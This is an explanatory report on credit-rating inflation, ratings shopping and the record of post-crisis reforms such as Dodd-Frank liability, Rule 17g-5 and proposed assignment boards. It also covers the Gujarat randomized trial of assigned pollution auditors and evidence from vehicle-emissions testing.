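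That pattern makes a general change in S&P's standards unlikely, but shopping could still explain part of the pattern. Issuers hear each agency's preliminary view before they choose. If S&P's new method gave ratings that were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than its rivals' ratings, issuers would have hired S&P mainly for the deals where its ratings were higher. Large issuers may have been better at choosing agencies this way. The earlier perfect agreement was also based on few deals, because the market for fusion securities was closed from mid-2008 to mid-2010.

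S&P recovered some of its market share, although Baghai and Becker point out that it may also have changed its prices. In 2015 S&P paid about $58 million to settle SEC charges that included making misleading statements about the new criteria, and accepted a one-year ban from rating fusion deals.

After damaging its reputation, S&P still needed issuers to hire it, and it could offer them higher ratings. If investors had hired it instead, the damage would have given it a reason to become more careful.

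### Why leniency was greatest in complex products

Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds changed by a fraction of a notch, while Griffin and Tang's estimate for CDOs was eight notches. Part of this difference comes from the studies' methods. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P with Moody's, which also charged issuers, so they could not detect leniency that the two agencies shared. Baghai and Becker's comparison has the same limitation. Griffin and Tang used the agency's own model and standards as the benchmark, which reveals leniency even if every agency is equally lenient.

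But CDOs also gave issuers more power over the agencies. An agency can rate a large company from its public accounts without being asked, but it can't rate a CDO this way if the bank withholds the details. The bank can therefore prevent an unwelcome rating from appearing.

Banks could also design a CDO to get the rating they wanted, whereas a manufacturer can't rebuild its business every time it wants to sell a bond. Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they could often predict a CDO's rating before asking for one. If the rating was too low, they could change the CDO's debts or the size of its tranches and try again.

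Few banks arranged CDOs, so each was a valuable client for the rating agencies. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn attribute the rating industry's growth mainly to complex products. Griffin and colleagues also cite a comparison across types of debt, which found that ratings were more inflated for the types that earned agencies more income.

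Finally, CDOs had little history to check ratings against. Agencies have followed corporate defaults for decades, but nobody had seen how these new securities would behave in a severe downturn. The ratings depended heavily on how many borrowers were assumed to default together, and Moody's and S&P differed most on this assumption. An analyst could defend a generous figure, and investors had no record of failures to show that it was wrong.

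These conditions appeared together, so we cannot tell from the studies how much each contributed. Commercial mortgage securities are also complex, and S&P's ratings of them rose by much less. But by 2012 the crisis had made investors more suspicious, and S&P was trying to return to a market where Moody's and Fitch were already rating the same deals.

### Private ratings held by insurers

Much of the recent growth has been in private letter ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors can see. American life insurers buy much of the debt rated this way. Insurers' holdings of it rose from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bonds, according to Columbia Business School figures in Private Equity Wire.

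Here the insurer buying the debt may want a high rating as much as the seller does, because a high rating lets the insurer hold less capital. Policyholders would suffer if the insurer failed, but they cannot see the rating. Other investors cannot see it either, so they cannot compare it with what they know about the borrower.

Small agencies issue most ratings of private securities. According to International Monetary Fund figures reported by Institutional Investor, the three large agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to 7,000. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give higher ratings, and that this could "lead to inflated assessments of creditworthiness" (quoted in *BIS flags risk of inflated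 private loan credit ratings*, 2025).

Neither the warning nor the growth shows that the ratings are inflated. Zawacki (2026) attributes insurers' purchases to the expansion of private lending and the insurers' search for higher returns. They might have bought the same debt even if the ratings had been strict.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of American state insurance regulators, came closer to measuring leniency by having its own analysts grade privately rated securities. According to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, the private ratings differed from the analysts' grades by an average of 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. In 17 cases, the agency rated a security investment grade when the analysts graded it junk.

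KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, says the NAIC later retracted the report, so these figures are weak evidence. KBRA also accuses Fitch of using the retracted data to win business from smaller rivals. Both companies have an obvious interest in the argument. KBRA once paid a $2 million fine for failing to follow rating standards on commercial mortgage bonds and other complex debt, according to National Mortgage News (*Ratings shopping never died in CMBS market now facing crisis*).

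In June 2026 the Columbia researchers concluded that private ratings systematically understate risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). They estimated that life insurers might need another $4.5 billion of capital. That is less than 1% of the privately rated debt, though a few insurers could account for much of the shortfall.

KBRA disputed the findings. In its reply, *Private Credit* (2026), KBRA called the paper "somewhat valuable as a retread of previously published statistics" but agreed that it raised an important question about using private ratings to set capital requirements. Few of these loans have been through a long recession, so default rates can't yet show who is right.

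Since January 2026, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body for US state insurance regulators, has had the power to challenge private credit ratings, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. In September, it was planning further checks on the ratings and valuation of insurers' $1.2 trillion in private credit, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*.

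## Which credit-rating reforms changed anything?

After the financial crisis, Congress tried to make rating agencies more careful, mainly through the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, a broad reform of financial regulation. Kane (2020) explains in *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* that the law doesn't let the SEC regulate the substance of a rating or the method behind it. The SEC therefore can't tell an agency that its AAA rating is too generous. It can change what agencies disclose and what they stand to lose, and check whether they follow their own procedures.

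SEC staff now check every year whether agencies follow their own rating procedures. In 2011 they found that every recognised agency had failed to do so in some respects. Reports from 2013 onwards describe better compliance, although the 2019 report still lists lapses. These checks are useful because S&P's departures from its own model were among the clearest signs of catering before the crisis. But compliance doesn't guarantee accurate ratings, and an agency can also write a lenient procedure and follow it, as S&P may have done for fusion deals in 2012.

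### Assignment by a public board

Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed the most direct remedy, which was to stop issuers from choosing their own rating agency. Their amendment covered structured finance products, such as CDOs. According to HousingWire, an issuer would have submitted each new product to a board under the SEC, which would have assigned an agency at random. The Senate passed the amendment by a wide majority in May 2010, but the final act did not include it.

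Accounts of its removal differ in emphasis, though they could both be true. *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess, 2015) attributes it to an outcry from the rating industry. A commentary from CEPR, a Washington think tank, blames Barney Frank, who led the House Financial Services Committee and arranged for the SEC to study the idea before anything took effect.

The compromise became section 939F of the act. The text, in the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), gave the SEC 24 months to study assignment and report to Congress. After that, the SEC "shall" create a system that prevents issuers from selecting the agency, and it must use the Senate's version unless it finds a better one. But this applies only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", and the section sets no deadline for the rule. This wording left the SEC largely free to decide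 whether to act, which explains much of what followed.

SEC staff published the study on 18 December 2012, about five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, it compared an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on sharing information, and other ways of paying agencies. The staff chose none of these options. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that they wanted more research before any decision. They recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. Seven years later, Kane mentioned that an advisory subcommittee was still considering alternative payment models. The SEC has never set up the board. The 2012 study is still the only report on assigned ratings listed in the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, which runs to April 2026.

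The practical objections to assignment were serious. Congress asked the SEC to consider how to set fees, how to measure accuracy, whether assignment was constitutional and whether it would create moral hazard. Investors might assume the government stood behind a rating from an agency that a public board had picked, and so take more risk. A lottery also removes the reward for good work as well as for leniency, because an agency gets the same number of deals either way. To reward good work, the board would have to measure performance and give better agencies more deals, but performance is hard to measure when defaults are rare and take years to appear.

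Dyess also notes that few small agencies had the experience to take a random share of the ratings, because Moody's, S&P and Fitch rated about 95% of debt issues. He suggests a fund to help smaller agencies gain that experience. He argues that the board would have to make issuers use the assigned rating, because an issuer that disliked it could otherwise buy a better one elsewhere and advertise that instead. Dyess expected the board to be hard to run and to create new conflicts of interest, but he preferred it to the other options because, in his view, only assignment would break the link between issuer and agency. Neither he nor the critics had any results from the rating market to support their predictions.

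### Access for agencies that nobody hired

Banks could block an unwelcome rating of a CDO by withholding its details. The SEC tried to stop this by amending its Rule 17g-5, and agencies had to follow the new version from June 2010.

Under the rules described in the SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019), a hired agency keeps a password-protected website listing every structured product it is rating. The bank or other arranger posts everything it gives the hired agency on a second website at the same time. Any other recognised agency can read these files after certifying to the SEC that it will use them only for ratings. It can then publish an unsolicited rating, which the issuer did not ask for. The SEC hoped that such ratings would expose lenient agencies, and that hired agencies would find it easier to resist pressure if a rival could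 contradict them.

Hardly any agency took up the offer. An industry group told the SEC in 2018 that very few agencies had asked for access. In November 2025, three trade associations (CREFC, MBA and SIFMA) wrote in their *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* that they knew of no unsolicited rating since the rule took effect, and of no investor who had asked an outside agency for one on an existing deal.

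The associations want the SEC to abolish the posting requirement, so they have a reason to describe it as useless. Their account also draws mainly on commercial property finance. Still, an unsolicited rating serves its purpose only if investors hear about it, and these associations represent much of the market where such ratings would appear. They are unlikely to have overlooked more than a handful.

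The rule gave agencies information about securities they weren't hired to rate, but nobody pays for those ratings, and rating a complex security takes skilled work. An agency that publishes a harsh unsolicited rating also risks annoying a bank that might later hire it. Agencies that open the files for ten or more securities in a year must rate at least a tenth of those securities.

Few agencies are also left to do the checking. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* counts six agencies registered to rate asset-backed securities and assumes that two rate each deal, which leaves four to check it. Egan-Jones, known for charging investors, is not one of the six. It has sought approval on and off since 2013, and the SEC turned down its latest application in August 2026, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Ratings*.

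SEC staff estimate that the rule costs the industry about $14.1 million a year. That is roughly $9,500 for each of the 1,480 or so new deals a year, although more than four-fifths of the money is spent on updating the files of older deals. The associations also complain that the rule slows feedback on the terms of a deal, because arrangers must post even what they say aloud and so often write to agencies instead of talking to them. This delay may be the rule's one useful effect, since quick feedback makes it easier for a bank to adjust a deal until it gets the rating it wants.

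Even if it produces no ratings, the rule might deter leniency by making hired agencies fear that a rival could check their work, but that fear can't be very strong after 15 years in which almost no rival did. The SEC told its staff in 2019 to evaluate the rule's effectiveness, and Kane asked the industry for suggestions in 2020. The posting requirement was still in force when the associations filed their petition.

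### Greater legal liability

Agencies had long argued in court that their ratings were opinions, which American law protects as free speech. Investors who sued had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and few cases reached trial. Under Dodd-Frank, investors needed to show only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly. The law also made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies, and both changes took effect immediately.

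More liability could make agencies work harder, but it could also just make them give lower ratings, because investors sue over ratings that were too high and almost never over ratings that were too low. Suppose an agency loses nine times as much when a bond it rated safe defaults as when a bond it rated junk is repaid. It does best to rate a bond junk whenever the chance of default is above 10%. If the law raises the first loss to 19 times the second, the threshold falls to 5%. The agency then rates more bonds junk without getting any better at telling good bonds from bad.

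*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) tested which of these happened, using 26,625 rating announcements on the bonds of non-financial American companies from January 2006 to May 2012. After allowing for each company's finances, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the law as before. The odds of a "false warning", a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

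Investors also seemed to learn less from downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the law and by 0.65% after it. The average fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%, though this difference was only weakly significant. Bond prices reacted to upgrades much as they had before. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that agencies lowered ratings to protect themselves, and that investors therefore gave the downgrades less weight.

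The result depends heavily on the adjustment for companies' finances. As the economy recovered, the average rating in the sample rose from BB+ to BBB−, and the share of false warnings dropped from 44.8% to 39.2%. The finding is only that ratings improved less than companies' finances did. The same gap would appear if the accounts showed improvements that analysts had good reason to distrust.

False warnings are also a poor measure of accuracy. Most junk bonds survive any given year, so almost every junk rating counts as a false warning, and an agency that gives more junk ratings will almost automatically produce more false warnings. Dimitrov and colleagues found the same result when they allowed two years for a default, but most junk bonds survive that long too. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, either before or after the law, so the study could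 not detect the benefit Congress wanted, fewer safe ratings for borrowers about to fail.

The price reactions are better evidence because investors had money at stake, but they too have other possible explanations. The earlier period includes the worst of the crisis, when a downgrade could signal that a company was close to collapse. Agencies also changed ratings by fewer notches at a time after the law, and a smaller downgrade should move prices less.

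Dimitrov and colleagues best answer such doubts by comparing industries. S&P and Moody's had more profit to protect in industries where Fitch was weak, so if fear of liability was driving the change, the change should have been largest there. In the quarter of the sample where Fitch had the smallest market share, the odds of a junk rating more than doubled, and the average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.49% to 0.40%. Neither changed significantly elsewhere. A general recovery would explain this only if it had affected those industries differently.

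The extra caution may also have had harmful effects outside the bond market. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies cut borrowing and investment after the law passed, relative to similar unrated companies. They suggest that the low-rated companies feared a further downgrade, whether or not they deserved one.

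None of this evidence comes from structured products, where ratings had been most lenient. Dimitrov and colleagues left them out because so much else about that market had changed. Dodd-Frank did include a harsher provision that affected these products. It made agencies liable as experts for errors in any rating quoted in a registration statement, the document an issuer files with the SEC before a public sale. Agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Sales of asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for structured products. The agencies were able to avoid the liability because issuers needed the ratings more than the agencies needed that business.

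### Payment by investors

No reform has required investors to pay for ratings. Dodd-Frank only ordered studies of other ways to pay agencies. But researchers could study what happened when Egan-Jones, which charged investors, competed with agencies that charged issuers.

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's rating changes also moved the market more, according to the CFA Institute's summary of the study, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014). Egan-Jones began to cover different companies at different times, so a single event, such as a recession or a new law, is unlikely to explain the result.

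However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and its subscribers were probably most interested in those whose prospects were changing. S&P's analysts may have started paying closer attention to the same companies for the same reason. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. S&P's ratings may therefore have improved partly because its analysts had more information. That would still be a benefit of Egan-Jones's coverage, but it would not be evidence that S&P had stopped catering to issuers.

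Being paid by investors does not in itself make an agency stricter. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. This doesn't contradict Xia. If competition from Egan-Jones made S&P better, comparing the two after that improvement understates how useful Egan-Jones was.

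Free-riding is the main obstacle to relying on such agencies. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $10,000 to each of 50 funds, or $500,000 in total. If 45 of the funds can learn the rating without paying, the other five will pay at most $50,000 and the agency will lose money. Ratings are even easier to share now than in the days of photocopiers. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between the two kinds of agency and finds that investor-paid ratings are more accurate, but that free-riding helps to prevent them from taking over the market. It also finds that they leave society worse off, because two agencies do the same research. That conclusion gives little weight to the kind of competition Xia studied, in which the duplicated research is useful if it improves the other agency's ratings.

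Investors can also have a stake in whether a rating is high or low. A fund gains from a higher rating if it owns the company's bonds, and from a lower one if it has bet against them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes at least three instances in which Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones, learned which way a client had bet. These instances show that pressure was possible, but not that he changed a rating because of it. Capital rules give insurers a more lasting interest in high ratings, so an agency that charged mainly insurers might be no stricter than one that charged issuers.

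### Rotation in Europe

European Union Regulation 462/2013 limits how long a rating agency can keep a client, but only for re-securitisations (securities backed by other securitised debt), which are a small part of the market. After four years at most, the issuer must use another agency for products built on the same originator's assets. The European Commission had first proposed requiring issuers in general to rotate agencies.

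Few issuers created re-securitisations after the crisis, and from 2019 another European law banned most of them. The rotation rule therefore applied to almost nothing, so its record can't show whether rotation makes ratings stricter.

In theory, mandatory rotation of rating agencies should help only a little. An agency that knows it must leave has less to gain by pleasing the issuer. But the issuer still chooses the replacement, and other issuers can see how generous the departing agency has been.

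### Selection by the regulator

American insurance regulators, acting through the NAIC, went further than any other authority in taking the choice of assessor away from issuers. During the crisis, agencies downgraded thousands of mortgage securities that insurers owned, which would have required insurers to hold much more capital. The NAIC stopped relying on ratings for these securities. It hired the investment firm PIMCO in 2009 to estimate losses on securities backed by home loans, and BlackRock in 2010 to do the same for those backed by commercial property.

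Neither firm depended on the issuers for this work, so their estimates should have been free of pressure to please them. But the NAIC also changed how it turned an estimate into a capital requirement. Suppose an insurer had bought a bond at 100 cents on the dollar and later wrote it down to 60. If the firm expected the bond to pay back 65, the insurer faced no further expected loss and needed hardly any capital, even if an agency had rated the bond as junk. The new rules largely removed the cushion that the old ones had required in case losses turned out worse than expected.

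Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* that the reform sharply reduced capital requirements for these securities. Insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, especially if they were short of capital. An unbiased estimate of the average loss could not replace the capital that insurers no longer had to hold against larger losses. The regulators had removed the issuer's influence over the assessor and relaxed the standard at the same time, which benefited insurers during the crisis.

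Because the two changes were made at the same time, the fall in capital is not evidence that PIMCO or BlackRock was lenient, or that they were more accurate than an agency chosen by the issuer would have been.

Federal regulators tried instead to reduce the value of a high rating. Dodd-Frank required them to remove ratings from their rules, so that a generous rating would no longer bring a legal benefit. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016) reports that regulators introduced other ways to judge credit risk, which have problems of their own. The requirement did not bind state insurance regulators, so the private ratings that insurers hold still count towards their capital requirements.

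### How strong is the evidence for each reform?

The table ranks the reforms by how much their record reveals about making ratings more accurate.

| Reform | Did it take effect? | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition from an investor-paid agency | Yes, without a rule | S&P's ratings became more informative | Moderate, from one small competitor |
| Access for unhired agencies | Yes, since 2010 | Almost no unsolicited ratings | Fairly strong that it failed, though partly from opponents |
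| Greater liability | Yes, for corporate bonds | Ratings lower than companies' finances implied, downgrades less informative | Moderate that ratings became more cautious, weak on accuracy |
| Loss estimates from firms the regulator hired | Yes, for insurers' mortgage securities | Much lower capital requirements | Good on capital, weak on the assessors |
| Rotation | Barely | Unknown | None |
| Assignment by a public board | No | Unknown | None from credit ratings |

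Only the access rule had a long trial and clearly failed. It depended on agencies volunteering to do unpaid work that might offend future clients. Liability changed ratings, but it penalized only one kind of mistake. Coverage by Egan-Jones had more effect than the right to read the files, possibly because Egan-Jones had a reason to contradict S&P and customers who would pay it to do so.

Rotation and assignment should be considered separately from the other reforms. The SEC never created an assignment board because the law was loosely worded and a series of studies and meetings followed, not because a trial had disappointing results. Experiments in other industries have tested having someone other than the company being assessed assign the assessor.

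## Does assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund restore honesty?

The American rating board was never created, but the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat agreed to test a similar idea. In 2009 and 2010, it let economists assign auditors to some industrial plants while others kept choosing their own. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. The economists could check directly whether the auditors had told the truth by measuring the plants' emissions again.

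### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. A plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

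The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, and the board could strike off an audit firm that filed inaccurate reports. Audit firms also had to give up a client after three years, so Gujarat already required the kind of rotation that Europe barely tried for credit ratings.

None of this stopped plants from shopping for cheap and favourable audits. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. Auditors and plants told the economists that some reports sold for as little as $200. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The board thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them.

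### How the trial worked

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile plants. The economists randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reformed system worked as follows:

- The economists drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
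- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. The study provided the money.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

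Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants in the ordinary system. Duflo and colleagues could then compare 1,118 audit readings from the two groups with back-checks of the same pollutant at the same plant.

### Too many readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of falsification concerned particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% of all plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

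The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-check readings did not. The cluster alone wouldn't prove that anyone lied, because plants might clean up only as much as they have to, or the government might have set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. In either case, the back-checks would have found the same cluster. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Those plants got worse readings than they deserved, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a plausible passing figure without measuring anything.

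Vehicle tests show a similar pattern. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found far fewer emissions results just above the legal limit than just below it. Immediately after the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed.

The Gujarat comparison covered eight air and water pollutants in all:

| Share of readings | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
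|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

In the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this to about 5%. Some falsification continued, since auditors in the reformed system reported twice as many readings just below the limit as the back-checks found.

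Part of the gap in the ordinary system might have arisen even if auditors were honest. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-check would happen, so they could have run their filters harder for the audit and polluted less that day. But plants in the reformed system also knew the audit date, so this can't explain why the gap was so much smaller there.

Individual audit firms reported differently under the reform, so it did not work only by attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. The same comparison using the back-checks showed a difference in the same direction, but it used fewer readings and was not statistically significant.

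### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at 408 of the plants. Among those that were not also in a separate experiment with extra inspections, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed system. J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

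Nearly all of the average improvement came from lower water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was also not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions but often stayed above the limit.

The board's penalties help explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit.

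The estimate also depends on a few plants in the ordinary system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also bad. The conclusion that pollution fell is more reliable than the exact figure.

Assigning assessors does not stop companies from avoiding assessment altogether. The reform did not make more plants submit to an audit. In both groups, about three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, although the penalty could be closure. Some claimed that the rule didn't apply to them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the ordinary system avoided filing.

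Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leaves out some of the plants' costs.

### Which part of the reform mattered?

The trial can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got all the parts together. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and the economists doubted that some would work alone. For example, if a common fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, the plants could keep choosing lenient ones.

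Pay for accuracy began a year later than the other reforms, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants in the reformed system, with no similar rise in the ordinary system. But the economists did not randomise this change, and they showed auditors their first-year accuracy scores at the same time. The auditors may have reacted partly to learning that someone was measuring their accuracy.

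The bonus was also too small to explain honest reporting by itself. Taking real measurements cost an auditor about $520 per audit, while the best-paid auditors earned only $350 more than the worst-paid. An auditor who cared only about the profit on a single audit would have kept inventing figures. Reporting had already improved in the first year, before the bonus began. Auditors probably feared that back-checks would cost them future assignments or their certificates. Duflo and colleagues offer tentative evidence for this, finding that audit firms began to report more accurately at plants in the ordinary system after a surprise back-check at one of those plants.

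New York State fixes the fee for vehicle emissions tests but lets drivers choose the garage, so garages can compete on leniency but not on price. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 private garages between 2007 and 2010, when the fee was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. A garage that lost a customer might also lose repair work worth thousands of dollars a year.

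Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within about two city blocks raised a garage's pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for area, mileage, age and model. Only 7% of cars failed, so the garage passed about one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The effect is small, but it includes only the leniency that one more competitor adds.

Garages in busy areas might have passed more cars for reasons unrelated to competition, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. These garages did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had a larger effect on cars from 2000 or earlier, whose tests were easier to manipulate. The rules made it easier to pass these cars by erasing their stored fault codes before the test. These results make competition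 for customers the most likely explanation for the leniency.

New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages in 2010, then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Leniency still increased with competition, so a fixed fee and official checks did not remove the problem while drivers could choose the garage. However, most garages also sold repairs, which gave them a stronger reason to please customers than the test fee alone.

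Auditors chosen at random can still differ in what they report. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied the private auditors who inspect working conditions at factories that supply large companies. What auditors reported varied with their experience and professional training, the mix of men and women on the team, and whether they had a continuing relationship with the supplier. A factory's result may therefore depend partly on which auditor it gets, and better training might improve audits no matter who assigns the auditors.

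Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, also reviewed research on financial auditors and on auditors who check compliance with government rules. They found that assessors tend to be more lenient when they have known the client for a long time or can sell it other services. Assigning auditors reduces the pressure from long relationships only if each assignment has a time limit, and the pressure from other sales only if the rules restrict what else an auditor may sell.

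### What happened after the trial?

According to 3ie (2019), which supported the research, the board approved a permanent version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015. Auditors would receive a predetermined fee, and academic experts would recheck their work. J-PAL reports that in March 2015 the board introduced software that assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a particular plant. The plants pay the fixed fee. 3ie does not list pay for accuracy among the changes.

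The policy blog gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether Gujarat had needed an expensive trial to discover that auditors are more honest when their clients don't choose or pay them. It argued that the ordinary system was a very weak baseline, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small projects such as school buildings. The direction of the result was predictable, but its size and the resulting fall in the plants' pollution were not. The blog also accepted that the trial had created the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.

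Later evidence is less encouraging. In 2022 India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national auditor, examined audit reports on 26 industrial sites for 2017 to 2019. According to CAG's *Other important issues*, only six reports calculated total air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. Some readings did not match those of the board's inspectors or of automatic monitors at the same sites. The board had not challenged the auditors about the missing figures and did not publish the reports. CAG concluded that these failings defeated the purpose of the scheme.

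CAG's findings show that random assignment did not guarantee complete or competent audits, but they don't show that auditors had become lenient again. CAG does not say whether the mismatched readings favoured the plants, and it took no measurements of its own. It also looked at large sites, such as power stations and refineries, while the trial covered small and medium-sized plants. Gujarat's government replied that its limits applied to the concentration of pollutants, not the total amount.

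The board was also short of staff. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of industries it had to supervise more than tripled, but it analysed only about 25% more pollution samples. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. The regulator in the trial had asked for help, and outside economists organised the draw, the payments and the back-checks. A regulator running the scheme for years on its own budget may not do it as well.

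India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental audits. Rule 13 requires random assignment, but another rule lets auditors accept work assigned by the company itself, and it is unclear how the two fit together. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) criticised the rules for not addressing the conflict of interest when companies pay their auditors.

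The national scheme has started slowly. According to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, in March 2026 the government chose the council, a public body, to run the scheme. In late May, the council was still telling auditors that application forms would be available soon.

### The costs of assignment

Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's ordinary market. Assigning auditors by lottery at a flat fee removes that reward, and the plan for a rating board has the same drawback. The trial partly restored the reward with its bonus for accuracy, but such a bonus requires an independent way to measure accuracy.

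Back-checks also need to carry a serious penalty to deter fraud. Suppose an auditor can save $520 by inventing the figures, and the regulator back-checks one audit in five and would expose the fraud. Cheating then loses money on average only if exposure costs the auditor more than $2,600, or about three times the trial's audit fee. If the regulator back-checks only one audit in 20, the penalty has to exceed $10,400.

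Those figures assume that a back-check reveals the truth, as it nearly did in Gujarat. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same point in the plant, with the same methods, and usually within two weeks. Nobody can test a credit rating so quickly. If a second assessment is only another expert's opinion, it can expose careless work or an unusually lenient assessor, but not mistakes that all the experts share.

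Changing auditors can also waste knowledge. Financial auditors need a long time to learn a large company's accounts, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such fields might last longer than a year. But longer assignments give auditors and clients more time to form the kind of relationship that Short and Toffel associate with leniency.

The organisation that assigns auditors must also know enough about the work to decide who is qualified, how many clients each auditor can handle and what a proper assessment costs. In the trial, the economists assigned plants to each audit firm in proportion to its number of certified teams, and based the fee on the board's own sampling charges. The old market price of $480 would not have covered the measurements.

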